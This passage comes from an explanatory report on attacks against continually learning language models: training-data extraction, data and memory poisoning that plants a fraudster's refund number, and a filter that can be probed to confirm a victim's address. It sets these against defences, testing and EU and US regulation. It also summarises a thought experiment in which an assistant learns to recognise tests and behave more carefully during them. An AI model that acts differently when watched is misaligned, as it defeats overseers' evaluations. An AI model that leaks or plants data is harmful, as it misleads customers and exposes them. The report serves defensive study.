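| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 2nd to 5th |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 1st |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 1st |

The secret number ranked first only in runs where ε was infinite, meaning the training had no privacy guarantee. The software clipped gradients and added some noise in those runs, but far too little to provide one. At ε = 10 the secret number scored lower than the average decoy, so the ranking did little to identify it.

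Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the weights, and because an attacker computes the losses around a secret from those weights, the guarantee covers the losses too. The researchers argue instead that it leaves the shape of the loss around a secret exposed. At ε = 10, the chance of picking the right number from all billion possibilities is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵, plus δ. With a list of 100 candidates, the bound at ε = 10 rules out almost nothing, and at ε = 500 it rules out nothing in practice for any list. None of the results in the table contradicts the theorem.

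The limit also depends on how many records contain the secret. A correct calculation of ε already accounts for the model's 20 passes through the data, but not for a second record with the same secret. Two records at ε = 10 each would raise the limit for a nine-digit number from two in 100,000 to almost one in two, before counting δ.

The attacker also needs the model's loss on text they choose, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Services for developers are more exposed, since most of the fine-tuning providers that Li, Wu and colleagues surveyed offered token probabilities or planned to.

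The paper's evidence about usefulness is stronger. A loss of 0.71 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one half, while a loss of 4.81 means about one in 120. The model that did not leak the secret was therefore close to useless. However, the paper's models of this size were trained in batches of 64, where noise does the most damage, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much private training reduces usefulness at a larger scale.

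### What private training costs now

The best evidence on that trade-off comes from VaultGemma. Google tested it against Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) later had the same models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia articles supported.

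| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

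Google puts VaultGemma's performance at roughly the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. On the science articles, it did no better than GPT-2, even though the articles were written after GPT-2's training ended and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. In return, Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. When given the openings of about a million training passages, it never completed one, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model completed some.

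VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its pre-training data, so Fenwick would have to fine-tune it privately as well. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) confirmed this limit by adding secrets during fine-tuning and finding them exposed.

Ramesh and colleagues tested that step on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI, most of which covered products too recent for the model to know. Non-private training raised the share of correct claims on those AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private training, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. On the science articles, private training kept less than half of the gain. It did not measurably harm what the model already knew.

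They then invented facts and varied how often each appeared. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them even at that rate, 900 repetitions in all. Private training suppresses rare facts and secrets alike, because it can't distinguish the refund number that Fenwick wants the model to learn from the address that Fenwick wants it to forget. The fraudster's false number would probably be hard to learn too. DP-SGD may therefore resist small amounts of poison better than the group bound suggests, although nobody in this experiment was trying to get round it.

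Results for the privately trained medical chatbot in *PrivMedChat* (2026) look better. Its perplexity was 24 to 25, compared with 20 for ordinary fine-tuning and 37 for the original model. At ε = 7, the best privately fine-tuned version matched reference answers about as well as the ordinary one on measures of shared wording and meaning. But those measures mostly reward resemblance to the reference answer, and a medical answer can resemble it while giving the wrong dose. Perplexity is also a poor guide to accuracy. On many topics in Ramesh and colleagues' tests, the private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong.

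Private fine-tuning therefore seems better suited to teaching a model style than facts, which Fenwick could leave in its retrieval store. A small company may not have enough chats, however, because DP-SGD needs large batches. Ramesh and colleagues had to mix their few hundred test articles with 20,000 others for this reason.

### Cleaning the data and changing what the model learns

Removing duplicates takes little effort and helps against ordinary extraction, because most of the text that Barmina and colleagues recovered had appeared many times in the training data. It also stops repeated copies from weakening a differential privacy guarantee. But software that looks for identical passages will miss an address that a customer gives in three differently worded chats. A model can also learn a passage from a single remaining copy if it goes through the data many times, as GPT-2 did with invented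 facts that appeared once per pass.

Replacing personal details with invented ones works more directly, since a model can't leak a number it was never trained on. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction* argues that this helps models of any size and can be combined with any other defence. Replacement works only on details that the software recognises. It would catch a phone number more reliably than a customer's account of leaving her partner and the odd wiring in her new flat, though that account could identify her to anyone who knows her. The same study found that most of the drop in memorisation under DP-SGD came from taking fewer training steps, which can be done without adding noise.

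Fenwick's standard message confirming an engineer's visit is an easy case, because a simple program can replace the name and address before Sunday's training. That would remove the former partner's best opportunity at almost no cost.

Computing the loss only on the assistant's replies also reduces leakage, except for details that the assistant repeats back to customers. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests of Llama with the mixed maths and programming data, they could then recover the meaning of 1.88% of questions without poisoning and 2.89% with it. When training covered both sides of the conversation, poisoning raised the share from 3.79% to 10.1%.

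### Restricting what the attacker can see

Hiding token probabilities blocks loss probing and the ranked guesses that Tramèr and colleagues used. An attacker can still estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting answers, but this works only for likely answers. Hiding probabilities doesn't affect Furukawa and Oprea's attack, which doesn't need them.

Output matching compares each answer with the training data and blocks long copies, which stops the kind of extraction that produced whole pages of novels. But a filter for long passages will miss an eleven-digit phone number, and one strict enough to catch short strings would block many innocent answers. Output matching also misses reworded copies. For the poisoned Qwen2.5-14B on the mixed data, Furukawa and Oprea recovered 2.59% of the questions almost word for word, but recovered the meaning of 8.08%.

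A filter can even create a leak. If the assistant will repeat any address except one that appears in the private chats, the former partner can ask it to repeat each of his five candidates and see which one the filter blocks. Fenwick would also have to keep a copy of the chats for the filter to search, and protect that copy as carefully as the originals.

Query limits slow down anyone who wants data in bulk. When Furukawa and Oprea made 50 attempts per topic instead of 100, the share of maths questions they extracted from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 6.48% to 3.99%. Their attack takes at least 20,000 queries, so with a limit of 50 messages a day it would take more than a year from one account, but four days from 100 accounts. The limit would do little to stop the former partner, who wants one fact and can start from what he already knows.

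### Separate weights for each customer

A company can keep customers' data separate by using one base model for everyone and training a small addition to its weights for each customer, with LoRA or a similar method. The software loads only the addition that belongs to the logged-in customer. As with permission checks on stored documents, no prompt can then bring out another customer's chats. Poisoned data affects only the account that supplied it, and the company can remove a customer's data from the weights by deleting one file.

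The separation has to be complete. If the company averages the additions into a shared model so that customers benefit from one another's data, it recreates the federated learning setting, in which one malicious participant out of ten exposed most of the others' secrets. Separate weights also don't prevent leaks of the base model's training data or leaks between people who share an account.

Keeping separate weights for each customer works best for large customers. A law firm or a hospital may produce enough text to be worth training on, but a household that contacts its broadband company three times a year doesn't. Fenwick's supplier could keep separate weights for Fenwick and for a rival company, so that Fenwick's chats would never reach the rival's customers. But all of Fenwick's customers, including the woman who moved and her former partner, would still share one set of weights.

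## How should a model that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

A company whose model keeps learning should test every new version before customers use it, especially on subjects where an attacker would most want to change the model's answers, and should be able to return quickly to an earlier version. Few binding rules require this yet. The part of EU law that covers poisoned training data will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most testing and regulation is still designed for models that stay the same after release.

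### When a test describes an old version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that government testers examine a model after its developer has frozen the weights, and their report stays valid because customers get the same version. If the weights change while people use the model, the report no longer describes the model they are using.

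The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant through six months of such changes, during which nobody attacks it. The assistant learns about software vulnerabilities from legitimate security researchers, so it becomes better at exploiting them than it was when tested. Users who object to its refusals usually have honest reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise tests by their style and behave more carefully during them. The same weights hold its abilities and its safety training, so new learning can overwrite either. These are thought experiments, but Kongsilp's simulated models, which learned from polite customers to stop buying things, went wrong in a similar way.

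The argument only partly fits today's products. The essay concedes that developers still release updates as separate versions, which they can test one at a time. Even Cursor runs its test suites on each version before release, so its users get the version it tested. The five-hour cycle is mainly a problem for outside testers. If a government institute took two weeks to examine Composer, Cursor could replace the tested version about 67 times before the report came out.

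### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

The essay sets memory and retrieval aside, because the weights stay fixed and a company can delete a bad document. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, count both as learning. They describe a system by its state, which includes its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. It draws its answer *y* to a question *x* from a distribution that depends on the state:

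$$y\sim p(\,\cdot\mid z_{s,t},\,x)$$

Here *z* is the state after turn *t* of session *s*. In a completely frozen system *z* never changes, so one test covers every user, but in a system with memory *z* differs between users.

The evidence supports this broader definition. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the false preferences that Pulipaka and colleagues planted, while its weights stayed the same. A test with an empty memory would have found nothing wrong. Notes are easier to repair than weights but harder to test, because Fenwick has one set of weights and thousands of customer files. Fenwick could test each new version with the current shared guide loaded and with a sample of realistic files.

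Testing can also change the model if it learns from the test conversations. Fenwick can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for measuring a system partway through its learning.

### Why broad benchmarks miss planted material

Hillel and colleagues' poisoned models kept roughly their old scores on a general test, and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a planted falsehood affects one question in 10,000 and a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The chance that the benchmark includes even one affected question is

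$$1-0.9999^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

If one question in a 1,000-question benchmark tests a planted falsehood, and the model gets it wrong as a result, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points. But the score of a model that gets 80% of answers right typically varies by about 1.3 points from one random set of 1,000 questions to another. Even a benchmark of a million questions wouldn't help if the falsehood affected 100 of them, because it would lower the score by 0.01 points and chance would move it by about 0.04.

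### Asking about the likely targets

A company can instead keep a hidden list of "canary questions" about likely targets of attack and ask them of every new version. Fenwick's list would include the refund number, the rules for granting credits, and the checks a caller must pass before changing an account. OWASP similarly advises validating a model's outputs against trusted sources.

Testers need few attempts to find a false fact. If a new version gives the fraudster's number in 10% of answers, testers who ask 30 times have a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Some questions should offer a choice of answers, because Hillel and colleagues' invented animal showed up mostly in that kind of test.

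Bad habits are harder to detect because the old version already has them to some degree. Suppose a coding model wrote insecure code in 10% of its answers and its replacement does so in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs this many answers from each version:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{0.05^2}\approx 680$$

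Canary questions also draw on information that Hu and Duan's statistical defence lacked, because Fenwick knows whether it has really changed its refund number. The questions won't reveal poison on a subject nobody thought to list, or a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain.

Another kind of canary is an invented, easily recognised record that testers insert into the training data to check for leaks. NIST's attack taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes privacy audits that measure how far such records appear in the model's output. Fenwick could add an invented customer with an invented address to Sunday's chats and try to extract the address before Monday. If it succeeds, real addresses may be at risk too. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because an attacker may write better prompts.

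Frequent releases make false alarms a problem. If a company runs 20 independent checks on each version, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless versions will fail at least one. With a release every five hours, that is nearly one false alarm a day, and engineers may start to ignore them. Repeating a failed check on fresh answers would remove most false alarms, while a real change would probably fail again.

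Testers need to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If Fenwick accepts any version whose refusal rate for dangerous requests is at most half a percentage point below the last one's, the rate could fall by 26 points in a year without any version failing the check. For this reason, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, with a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the version that testers examined. Nobody has settled how to measure that distance. Bounds also make sense only for behaviour that should stay the same. Fenwick, for example, wants its model's knowledge of routers to change.

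### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged rollout, a small share of customers get the new version while the rest stay on the old one. This limits the harm from poison that the tests missed, but it may not reveal the poison. Suppose 100 Fenwick customers ask about refunds each week and 5% of them get the new version. At most five would be given the fraudster's number, instead of 100. If each of them has a one in ten chance of complaining before the trial ends, the chance that Fenwick gets any complaint is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Staff would do better to read the five chats than to wait for a complaint.

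Trials on customers also raise a legal question in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that developers routinely send some users' requests to an updated model and compare the results. The Act provides a regulated route for such trials with high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems or for general-purpose models.

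### Logs and rollback

A company can undo an update only if it knows what went into it. It needs provenance records for its data and a log that records, for each model version, the version it came from, the training settings, the test results and the customers who received it. OWASP recommends version control for datasets so that staff can see each change and spot tampering. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the US agency NIST may extend its advice on logging to cover events in a model's lifecycle, provenance and forensic evidence.

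The log has to cover notes and documents as well as weights. Suppose Fenwick restores last month's model but doesn't change the shared guide. If the poisoned model wrote the false refund number there, the restored model will still read it. Restoring last month's guide would remove the false number, but also every useful line added since. If the log records which version of the model wrote each note, staff need to check only the notes from suspect versions.

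Logging the chats themselves conflicts with promises to delete customers' data. Fenwick could instead log only record numbers, but then staff couldn't search deleted chats for the wording of an attack.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that automatically pause or reverse learning when a system becomes unpredictable. These would help when learning moves faster than staff can follow. But an attacker who discovered what trips the breaker could trip it deliberately to stop the model from learning at all.

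### Forecasting how a system will drift

A company can't fully test a general-purpose assistant after every lesson if each customer's copy learns separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose studying how a system changes over many lessons and predicting how it will change further.

Testers would first run copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real users. Some sessions would follow a script, some would use simulated customers who react to the answers, and in others the system would choose its own next step. At intervals, the testers would switch learning off and measure the system's abilities and tendencies. They would then use the results to train a monitor, a second model that predicts how the system will behave later, based on its current state and upcoming inputs. The monitor would also estimate the uncertainty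 of its predictions and flag inputs that looked like deliberate attempts to steer the system.

The proposal is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its one example of a working forecast is a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also explain why forecasting may fail. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small initial difference δ₀ between two copies grows roughly as

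$$\delta_t\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is the rate of growth. If the difference doubles every week, measuring the starting state 100 times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by less than seven weeks.

A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, and sandbox tests may never trigger the harmful one. Kongsilp's simulated shopping models behaved somewhat like this, as their first night of lessons largely decided whether they collapsed. No number of good runs can rule out a harmful pattern. Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in large language models, and an attacker would look for them deliberately.

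The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative places some hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check after every update that those features were still intact. This might reveal damage before it showed in the model's behaviour. However, current methods describe a model at a single moment and cannot reliably track its features as it learns.

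### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, sets two relevant duties for these systems.

Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning"). It also covers poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

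Neither paragraph mentions retrieval stores or agent memory. Paragraph 5 also sets a more general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and that duty probably covers a note planted in either.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the current dates:

| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
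|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

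The dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The third row leaves it unclear whether regulators will treat retraining as a significant change of design. If they don't, Article 15 may never apply to a recruitment tool that a company releases in early 2027 and afterwards only retrains. Fenwick's support assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 would not cover it.

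### Approving changes in advance

Under *Article 43* of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers can save work later by assessing a broader range of changes at the start.

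Poisoning could go unnoticed while the model stays within those limits. The Act requires providers to declare accuracy figures, but a falsehood planted on one subject would barely change them. Providers could make such poisoning easier to detect by including canary questions and their correct answers in the documented limits.

The rule also works poorly for systems that depend on one another. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the first system retrains it on more patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The ward system was designed for the old scores, so it may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification. An attacker who poisoned the first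 system could cause the same failure deliberately.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve planned changes to a device in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on using it for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

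This works best for a device with one measurable job, such as finding tumours in scans. Listing in advance everything a general-purpose assistant might learn would be much harder. Such assistants also lack an initial conformity assessment under the AI Act, as CERRE points out, so regulators have no baseline for comparison. Even for European medical devices, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the Act's exception fits with existing device law.

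### Voluntary guidance

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by what they control, such as the training data or the documents a model reads. It lists three goals for attackers, which are to compromise a system's integrity, privacy or availability, and adds a fourth for generative AI, which is to bypass a system's restrictions to misuse it. NIST warns that an evaluation measures vulnerability only at one moment, and recommends continuing evaluation after release. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said the proof supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026).

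Two other bodies name the attacks on agents more specifically. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that lists memory poisoning as a way to corrupt an agent's context. OWASP's separate list of risks for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes memory and context poisoning, as well as cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through connected agents. Both lists give security teams common terms, but companies don't have to follow them.

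### Duties at release or duties that continue

The AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough proxy for what a model can do. A fixed threshold is simple, and most small developers can see immediately that those rules don't apply to them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the threshold becomes unreliable if models gain abilities while in use. It is an even poorer guide to poisoning risk, which depends more on who can write to the system and what the system can do. Fenwick's assistant could mislead thousands of customers with a model far below any threshold.

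The alternative is a duty that continues after release, but it isn't clear who should have it. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that effectively stops its model from discriminating, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent causes the change but is the least able to notice or prevent it. Regulators may therefore want to monitor each user's copy, which would raise privacy concerns, or restrict how developers let their models learn.

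How hard it is to test and regulate a changing model depends largely on who holds the weights. Cursor and Fenwick each keep one set of weights for all their customers and decide what goes into every update, so responsibility can stay with them. Responsibility is harder to assign when customers run a learning model on their own computers, where the developer sees neither the data nor the resulting model.

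Continuing duties would be hardest on small companies. The European Union has extended some of the Act's concessions from small firms to slightly larger ones, whose fines are now capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. These measures don't make testing cheaper. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, so a small firm could take on a large supplier's duties by retraining the supplier's product.

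Testing costs depend more on the number of releases than on the number of customers. If a full set of checks cost €2,000, weekly updates would cost Fenwick €104,000 a year, whether it had 10,000 customers or a million. Monthly updates would cost €24,000. If every change had to be tested, a small company could cut its costs by updating its model less often, which would also give its staff more time to read the results before each release.
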